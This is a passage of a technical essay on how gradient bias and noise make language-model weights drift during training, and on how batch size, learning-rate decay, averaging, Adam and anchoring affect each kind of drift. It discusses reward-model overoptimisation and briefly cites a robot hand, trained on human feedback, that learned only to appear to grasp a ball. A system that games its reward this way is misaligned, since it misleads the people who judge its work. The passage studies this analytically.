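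A random walk also gives a high R² against time, because its position at each step includes all its earlier movement. The average is about 0.44 for walks of any length. The median R² values in reinforcement learning are well above that. A supervised fine-tuning run had a median of 0.43, close to the random-walk average, but a path that bends can produce the same value. That run also used a different task and a learning rate about 1,000 times higher than most of the other runs.

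Wang and colleagues report that the gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the dominant direction of the updates, so the steady part of the motion was almost invisible in any single step. The noise in each step was more than 30 times larger than the steady part. If the noise were independent between steps, the steady part would take more than 1,000 steps to account for half the squared distance, though it would stand out much sooner if movement were measured only along its direction. The straight paths also appeared when the researchers replaced Adam with plain SGD, so momentum does not explain them.

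Wang and colleagues argue that the noise itself makes the path straighter by preventing the model from learning rare patterns, so that only the frequent ones accumulate. To test this, they reversed the sign of the supervised loss on randomly chosen tokens, which raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. But reversing signs also shrinks the average gradient, by 20% when a tenth of the signs are reversed. Slower learning might therefore explain part of the effect, since a shorter path has less opportunity to bend.

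Wang and colleagues extended the straight line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 without further training. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems improved up to a predicted step of about 900 and then fell. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction. Extrapolation turns the noise from the first 300 steps into a bias by repeating it in the same direction, so the random displacement triples by step 900. Independent noise in a real run would typically grow by a factor of only √3 over the same interval.

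Regularly returning to ordinary training limited these errors. Alternating 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones brought the model to 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, while standard training took about 1,100 steps to get there.

The straight paths in these experiments probably reflect mostly useful learning, since a rule that checks answers is a much closer proxy for correctness than a learned reward model. Wang and colleagues did not test learned reward models. They also found that the weights stopped moving linearly around the time the variety of the model's answers collapsed, so a straight line may not describe a whole run even when a rule checks the answers.

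### Do small misalignments compound?

The argument that small misalignments compound over a long run has four premises:

- The bias keeps roughly the same direction.
- Nothing pulls the weights back.
- The target risk is sensitive to movement in that direction.
- Useful gains run out before the end of the run.

If all four are true, the term in T² eventually outweighs both the gains and the harm from noise.

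Developers can try to reduce the bias during training by collecting new human judgements of the language model's current answers and fitting a new reward model to those judgements. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the fitted constants A and C stay the same and that the distances d covered with successive reward models add up. With n reward models used in turn, their formula becomes d(A − C ln d + C ln n). The peak is then n times as far out and n times as high, which they expect to hold only up to some maximum n.

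New data do not correct errors that the raters keep making. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. New raters watching from the same angle might reward the same trick. The experiment with a gold reward model leaves out such errors because it treats the labels as correct. The premise is therefore much more plausible for shared human errors than for chance errors in one reward model.

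Curvature in the proxy loss eventually stops the weights from drifting, and a KL penalty adds curvature wherever moving the weights changes the outputs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence levelled off under stronger penalties, so the outputs did not drift indefinitely. But the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Like early stopping, it limited both useful and harmful changes, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

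A KL penalty compares outputs only on the training prompts, so it adds no curvature along a direction that only affects answers to other kinds of prompt. The premise can hold along such a direction even when the penalty is strong.

The harm from bias also depends on how sensitive the target is to the bias's direction, and most directions in weight space hardly affect a network's outputs. If the target is sensitive to only one direction in 1,000 and the bias points in a random direction, the expected harm is 1,000 times smaller than if the target were equally sensitive to all of them. The harm still grows as the square of the number of steps, so it takes about 32 times as many steps to reach any given level, and the run may end long before then.

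This objection is strong for biases from rounding or other accidents of the procedure, but weaker for biases from reward models. A reward model scores only outputs, so its gradient is zero along any direction that leaves them unchanged, and the bias it causes must lie along directions that affect what the model writes. Users may still not mind the change if, for instance, answers become only slightly longer.

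In some runs, the gains apparently don't run out before training ends. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no overoptimisation when they trained their largest model with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers. Their smallest model deteriorated almost immediately under every method they tried. Better models and training objectives can therefore postpone the decline, perhaps beyond the end of a run.

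Developers can also avoid the later growth in harm by stopping training at the peak. To find the peak, they must measure the target itself, because the proxy score keeps improving afterward. The argument is therefore strongest for long runs in which raters' shared errors push the model in a direction that nobody tests.

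## Detecting and limiting each kind of drift in a long run

One run gives a single displacement that mixes bias and noise. A second run from the same checkpoint, with different random choices, can separate them because only the bias repeats.

### Comparing repeated runs

Suppose two runs start from the same weights and draw their minibatches independently. Write their displacements as D₁ = M + Z₁ and D₂ = M + Z₂, where M is the average displacement over all possible draws and Z is what chance adds. The inner product D₁·D₂ multiplies the two displacements weight by weight and adds up the results. Every term containing a Z averages to zero, so

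E[D₁·D₂] = |M|²

The expected squared length of either displacement is |M|² + V, where V is the noise variance summed over all weights. Subtracting the inner product of the two displacements from the squared length therefore gives an estimate of V. If the bias is constant and the noise is independent, the inner product divided by the squared length is about T/(T + T*), the share of the squared displacement that comes from bias.

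The test works well in many dimensions, where two random displacements are almost perpendicular. In the earlier case, with 10,000 dimensions, b = 0.01 and a total σ of 1, bias moves each run by 10 over 1,000 steps and noise moves it by about 32. The distance from the start therefore still looks roughly like a random walk. But the expected inner product of two runs' displacements is 100, and under pure noise its standard deviation would be only 10. Real noise is concentrated in fewer directions, which weakens the test, but adding runs helps. Averaging over the 36 pairs from nine runs makes the standard deviation six times smaller.

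M contains everything that repeats, including useful learning and noise-induced drift. Repeating the test at a larger batch size B helps identify noise-induced drift, which shrinks as 1/B while the effect of a gradient bias stays the same.

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, used repeated runs to study the end of language-model training. In the schedule named in the title, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls to zero in a "cooldown". They took a 210-million-parameter model after 26,400 steps and ran nine cooldowns of 6,600 steps for each way of lowering the rate, using the same data in different orders. They then averaged the weights of the nine final models and split the loss in two:

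- bias: the loss of the averaged model minus the loss of a reference model that had trained for longer on the same data
- variance: the average loss of the nine separate models minus the loss of the averaged model.

Cooldowns that kept the learning rate high for longer had less bias and more variance. The best compromises between the two were a square-root shape, which falls quickly at first, and a straight line that starts at 70% of the previous rate. The pattern was similar with a smaller model, with another data set, and when the researchers measured distances between weights instead of losses.

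Their "bias" is mostly unfinished learning. The reference model minimises the same proxy loss, so the comparison can't reveal a mismatch between that loss and the target. The weight-space version also overstates the bias a little, because an average of nine runs still contains a ninth of a single run's noise variance. Inner products between different runs avoid this overstatement.

### Tests within a single run

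Developers usually can't afford to repeat a large run, but they can compare its two halves. Each half has a mean displacement of Tb/2 and a noise variance of Tσ²/2, so the cosine of the angle between the two displacements is roughly

(T²b²/4)/(T²b²/4 + Tσ²/2) = T/(T + 2T*)

The cosine is near 0 for pure noise, about 1/3 at the crossover step, and 0.83 at ten times the crossover step.

This test relies on the noise in the two halves being independent. An error that lasts for half the run looks like bias, so it helps to leave a gap between the halves that is longer than the errors last. Curvature has the opposite effect because it makes the second half partly undo the random movement of the first. Reshuffling the data does the same if both halves lie within one epoch, but not if each half covers whole epochs.

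Dremov and colleagues observed this kind of reversal over a few steps. While the learning rate was high, new gradients pointed slightly against the running average of recent ones, but during the cooldown they pointed slightly along it. The weights had probably been bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss, which would hide slow movement along its floor.

Fitting the displacement exponent, the slope of squared displacement against steps on logarithmic axes, also needs only one run. At a tenth of the crossover step, the expected slope is only 1.09, so the fit can easily miss a bias that will later dominate. Curvature can also hide a bias.

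Smoothing the path before testing it for steady movement can produce a false positive. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 2 billion parameters. They averaged successive checkpoints, eight at a time in the smaller models, and found that a straight line captured more than 94% of the variance among five consecutive averages. They argue that smoothing a random walk would not produce this result, so it implies steady movement.

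Averaged checkpoints from a random walk would also lie close to a line. In many dimensions, one line captures about 65% of the variance among five successive points of a random walk. If each point is an average over eight checkpoints, neighbouring points share most of their data, and the figure rises to about 96%. For the longer test, Zhou and colleagues report more than 80% for 16 averaged checkpoints, while a random walk gives about 84% with the same window of eight.

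Their loss measurements are better evidence of steady movement. Validation loss dipped in the middle of the line between neighbouring raw checkpoints, as it would if the weights had crossed a valley. Along the line between neighbouring averages, it fell steadily, and it kept falling for some distance when the researchers extended the line without further training. For Pythia-12B, this extrapolation raised the average score on four benchmarks to 57.5%, compared with 57.1% for plain averaging and 56.9% for the last checkpoint. The researchers used the same score to guide the extrapolation, so selection may explain part of the small gain.

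### What the weights cannot reveal

Two runs on the same data set share its sampling error, so the inner product of their displacements includes that error in the systematic part. If M₀ is the mean displacement over all data sets and Δ is the extra displacement due to one particular data set, the expected inner product is |M₀|² + E|Δ|² for runs that share data and |M₀|² for runs on separately collected data. The difference, E|Δ|², measures the effect of the data set.

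No test on weights alone can distinguish intended learning from bias against the target. Suppose two developers carry out identical runs, with the same proxy loss and random seeds, but one wants exactly what the proxy loss measures and the other wants something slightly different. Only the second developer's run is biased, yet both runs have the same weights at every step, so any test on those weights gives the same result for both.

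The second developer needs an independent measure of the target, such as careful human judgements not used in training. In principle, the developer could use these to estimate the target's gradient and compare it with the proxy's. If the target's gradient also varies by s between examples, n judgements leave a sampling error of s/√n, so detecting a gradient bias β in a known direction takes at least about s²/β² judgements. For the earlier reward model, with s = 2 and β = 0.02, that is 10,000.

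The target is often easier to measure at widely spaced checkpoints, because the effect of a bias grows with the distance the weights have moved. Averaging the weights of several runs before comparing checkpoints would reduce the noise.

### Learning rate and batch size

If the learning rate at step t is ηₜ, a constant gradient bias β moves the weights along a flat direction by

β Σηₜ

and the noise has variance

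(s²/B) Σηₜ²

Halving the learning rate halves the distance due to bias. It also halves the typical distance due to noise, because it quarters the noise variance. The ratio of the two distances changes only if the run also gets longer. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, the distance due to bias is the same but the noise variance is a tenth as large.

Decaying the learning rate doesn't improve this ratio in a flat direction. If the rate falls linearly from η to zero over T steps, the learning rates sum to ηT/2 and their squares to η²T/3, compared with ηT and η²T at a constant rate of η. The bias then moves the weights half as far as it would at the constant rate, and the noise moves them 58% as far. For a given number of steps and a given sum of learning rates, a constant rate produces the least noise.

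Learning-rate decay helps in curved directions, where the effect of early noise has already faded. The remaining variance is about ηs²/(2hB), which falls with the learning rate, while the displacement due to bias stays at β/h. In the earlier example with h = 0.1 and η = 0.1, noise scatters the weights by 0.7 around a bias of 0.1. Lowering η to 0.001 eventually reduces the scatter to 0.07, less than the bias. At that rate the relaxation time is 10,000 steps, so an abrupt drop would take thousands of steps to have its full effect.

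Grosse points out that learning-rate decay may be unnecessary when gradients contain no noise. *Straight to Zero* (2025) similarly argues that decay helps language models mainly by averaging out gradient noise late in training, and that this matters more in longer runs. In that paper, "bias" means the remaining influence of the starting weights, which fades with training, unlike a mismatch with the target.

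In *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression*, Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026) prove a version of this for a simple model trained in a single pass. For a fixed number of updates, the error from unfinished learning depends on the learning rates over the whole run but not on the batch sizes. The error from noise depends on a shorter final stretch, because decay and curvature erase most earlier noise. They also show that the best way to divide a fixed number of examples among steps is to make the batch size at step t proportional to √κₜ, where κₜ measures how much of that step's noise remains at the end. A step with four times the κₜ of another should therefore get twice as many examples.

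Batch size has no effect on the crossover if developers count examples instead of steps. In the simplest model T* = s²/(Bβ²), so the number of examples at the crossover is

BT* = s²/β²

With s = 2 and β = 0.02, this is 10,000 examples, or 100 steps at a batch size of 100 and one step at a batch size of 10,000. Detecting the bias directly takes the same number of target judgements.

For a fixed number of examples, a larger batch size B means fewer steps, so at the same learning rate the distances drifted from bias and from noise both shrink in proportion to 1/B. Developers often raise the learning rate in proportion to B to make up for the lost steps, and this restores both distances exactly. A larger batch can make training faster without changing the ratio of bias to noise in the drift.

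### Averaging weights

Averaging the final weights of K independent runs divides the noise variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging reduces only errors that differ between runs. Stochastic rounding makes a repeated rounding error random, so averaging can then reduce that error too.

Dremov and colleagues compared averaging with longer training. They ran four cooldowns from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaged the resulting models. For every cooldown shape, the averaged model was better than the separate models. The cooldowns with high variance and low bias gave the best averages, as expected if averaging removes only the variance. But one longer run on all the same data was better still, perhaps because the model was still learning and the longer run could move further.

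Developers can also average checkpoints from one run. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to giving less weight to later updates. Each update is included only in the checkpoints saved after it, so in a uniform average the weight on each update falls from about 1 for the first to about 0 for the last, as if the learning rate had decayed linearly. The equivalence applies only to updates that have already happened, because a real decay would also have changed the parameters at which later gradients were computed.

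If the per-step errors are eₜ and the average covers the whole run, its displacement is approximately

Σ(1 − t/T)eₜ

In a flat direction, averaging the iterates over T steps reduces the displacement from a constant per-step bias b to Tb/2, half its final value. It reduces the variance from independent per-step noise to Tσ²/3, a third of its final value, so the root-mean-square noise displacement falls to 58%. Linear learning-rate decay gives the same reductions. Averaging therefore does not make the bias easier to see, because it shrinks the bias slightly more than the noise.

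Averaging does much more against noise in a curved direction. If the average covers the last W steps and W is much longer than the relaxation time, its noise variance is about

s²/(Bh²W)

The learning rate cancels, because a higher rate causes more scatter but also makes it average out sooner. The displacement due to bias is still β/h, so it exceeds the scatter once W is greater than s²/(Bβ²), the crossover step T*. In the example with h = 0.1, averaging over 10,000 steps reduces the scatter from 0.7 to 0.1, the same size as the displacement.

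Tian and colleagues compared checkpoint averaging with learning-rate decay on a language model with 16.3 billion parameters. They took a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and trained it on another 400 billion, either with a decaying learning rate or at a constant rate with checkpoint averaging. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, and the best model from the decay run scored 62.67. The period covered by the average mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. A constant rate also lets the weights move further along flat directions, which may explain part of the advantage but would also increase the drift caused by bias along those directions.

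Averaging helps less once the learning rate has decayed. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token training run in which the developers tried three averaging periods at each checkpoint and reported the best. The averages were better than the raw checkpoints while the learning rate was constant, but the gap narrowed during the decay. The developers still chose an average spanning 500 billion tokens as the final base model. Zhou and colleagues saw the same narrowing in smaller models. Both results fit the calculation, since decay and averaging remove much of the same noise.

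### Momentum and Adam

Vidyasagar notes that momentum that keeps a constant fraction μ of the previous update is equivalent, after a change of variables, to a learning rate of η/(1 − μ). This is why momentum leaves the crossover unchanged in a flat direction. In a curved direction with μ = 0.9, the bias still ends at β/h, but the noise variance is about 10 times as large as without momentum if the learning rate is small. Lowering η by a factor of 10 restores roughly the original drift in both flat and curved directions.

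Adam also divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Where noise dominates, that size is about s/√B, so the average movement per step is about

ηβ√B/s

and the noise per step is about η. The division affects both parts equally, so the crossover step for a single weight stays the same. But it changes which weights drift the most. Suppose two weights have the same gradient bias of 0.001, with noise of 1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Under SGD, the bias moves both equally far. Under Adam, the bias moves the weight with less noise about 100 times as far.

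The effect of batch size also changes with Adam. At a fixed learning rate, a larger batch leaves the distance due to noise near η√T, but the distance due to bias grows as √B until the bias is no longer small compared with the noise. For a fixed number of examples, scaling the learning rate as √B keeps both distances the same. Dremov and colleagues found approximately this rule when they searched for the best learning rate during the cooldown, where a batch ten times larger needed a rate about 3.2 times higher.

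Adam's division also makes some curved directions relax sooner. Grosse analyses optimisers that divide the gradient by a power of the curvature. Dividing by the square root changes the relaxation time in a direction with curvature h from 1/(ηh) steps to 1/(η√h). At η = 0.01 and h = 0.0001, it falls from a million steps to 10,000. The bias still ends at β/h, but the noise settles at a higher level. Adam resembles this case if gradient noise dominates and the noise variance is proportional to curvature, so a direction that is flat for SGD may not be flat for Adam.

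Dividing by a gradient's size can also create a bias. Suppose a gradient is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, so its mean is zero. An optimiser that uses only the sign turns the +9 into +1, so the average becomes −0.8 and the weight drifts steadily. Adam largely avoids this if it averages squared gradients over a long period, because the divisor then hardly depends on the latest gradient. Dremov and colleagues found that longer averaging of the squared gradients consistently improved the cooldown, though they did not test whether reduced bias was the reason.

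### Pulling the weights back

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and anchoring pulls them towards an earlier version of the model. Either pull adds a gradient of λ times the distance from that point, which acts like extra curvature. In a direction with curvature h, the displacement due to bias then settles at β/(h + λ) and the noise variance at about ηs²/(2B(h + λ)). A strong pull reduces bias more than noise, because the typical distance due to noise falls only in proportion to 1/√(h + λ).

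The restoring slope acts on useful learning as well. Suppose training starts at 0, the target risk is lowest at m, and the gradient bias is β. With a pull towards the start, the weights settle around

(hm + β)/(h + λ)

With h = 0.001, m = 20 and β = 0.01, training without a pull ends at 30, an overshoot of 10. A pull of λ = 0.0005 stops it exactly at 20. In another direction with the same h and m but no bias, the same pull stops the weights at 13.3 instead of 20. If the bias points back towards the start, the pull adds to the error. The best strength therefore differs between directions, and finding it requires a measure of the target. A single penalty on the whole model is a compromise between directions. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence.

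Weight decay in language-model training is often strong enough to affect drift. Tian and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.000478 and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, which give a relaxation time of about 21,000 steps. This is much shorter than the roughly 1.2 million steps that 10 trillion tokens takes at their batch size. In a direction that the loss doesn't constrain, the drift from Adam's noise would level off at about 0.05. A steady push of half a percent of the typical gradient size would eventually move the weight just as far. Weight decay stops this drift from growing forever, but it pulls the weights towards zero, which need not be close to the weights that work best for users.

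A fixed anchor limits how far the model can move, and some developers replace it with a moving one. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a running average of the model's own weights as the anchor during reinforcement learning. At each step, the anchor keeps a fraction a of its old value and takes 1 − a from the current model. Under a constant gradient push g, and with λ again the strength of the pull, their equations imply that the model settles at a distance of

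ηg/(1 − a + ηλ)

ahead of the anchor. With a fixed anchor, a = 1 and this distance is g/λ, where movement stops. With a moving anchor, the model and the anchor keep moving together, at (1 − a)/(1 − a + ηλ) times the speed without a penalty. If 1 − a and ηλ are both 0.001, the penalty halves the speed but never stops the drift. In a flat direction it reduces long-run noise distance by the same factor, so the crossover step is unchanged.

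Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, and their moving-anchor method raised its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, the method raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. A fixed anchor may therefore have been limiting useful learning in these tasks. They also found that training collapsed without some KL penalty when they updated all the weights. Both tasks have checkable answers, so the experiments do not show whether a moving anchor would be safe with a learned reward model, whose errors it would allow to accumulate.

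The gradient of the KL penalty can also be biased or noisy. Computing it exactly takes a lot of memory because the calculation covers every possible next token. Zhang and Ba compared two approximations. The first covers only the most likely tokens, which makes it biased. The second also includes a random sample of the other tokens, which corrects the bias but adds noise. In a synthetic test, the unbiased version had the smaller error only when the sample was large enough.

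A bias can sometimes help. One incomplete form of their estimator also pushes probability away from the likeliest tokens. When the researchers deliberately kept this push, average accuracy on the search tasks rose from 36.4% to 42.5% for one version of the penalty. The steady push towards more varied answers apparently helped on those tasks, and this could be detected only by measuring accuracy.

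| Lever | Drift due to bias | Drift due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch, same number of SGD steps | Unchanged | Variance falls as 1/B |
| Learning rate 10 times lower, 10 times as many steps | Unchanged | Variance falls to about a tenth |
| Linear decay to zero, flat direction | Distance halves | Variance falls to a third |
| Slow decay, curved direction | Stays at β/h | Variance falls with the learning rate |
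| Average of K independent runs | Unchanged | Variance falls as 1/K |
| Average over a whole run, flat direction | Distance halves | Variance falls to a third |
| Average over the last W steps, curved direction | Stays at β/h | Variance falls as 1/W |
| Momentum μ, flat direction | Distance grows by 1/(1 − μ) | Distance grows by 1/(1 − μ) |
| Adam's normalisation | Grows in weights with little noise | About η per step in every weight |
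| Weight decay or a fixed anchor | Capped, along with useful learning | Capped, but less strongly reduced |
| Moving anchor, flat direction | Slowed but not capped | Slowed by the same factor |
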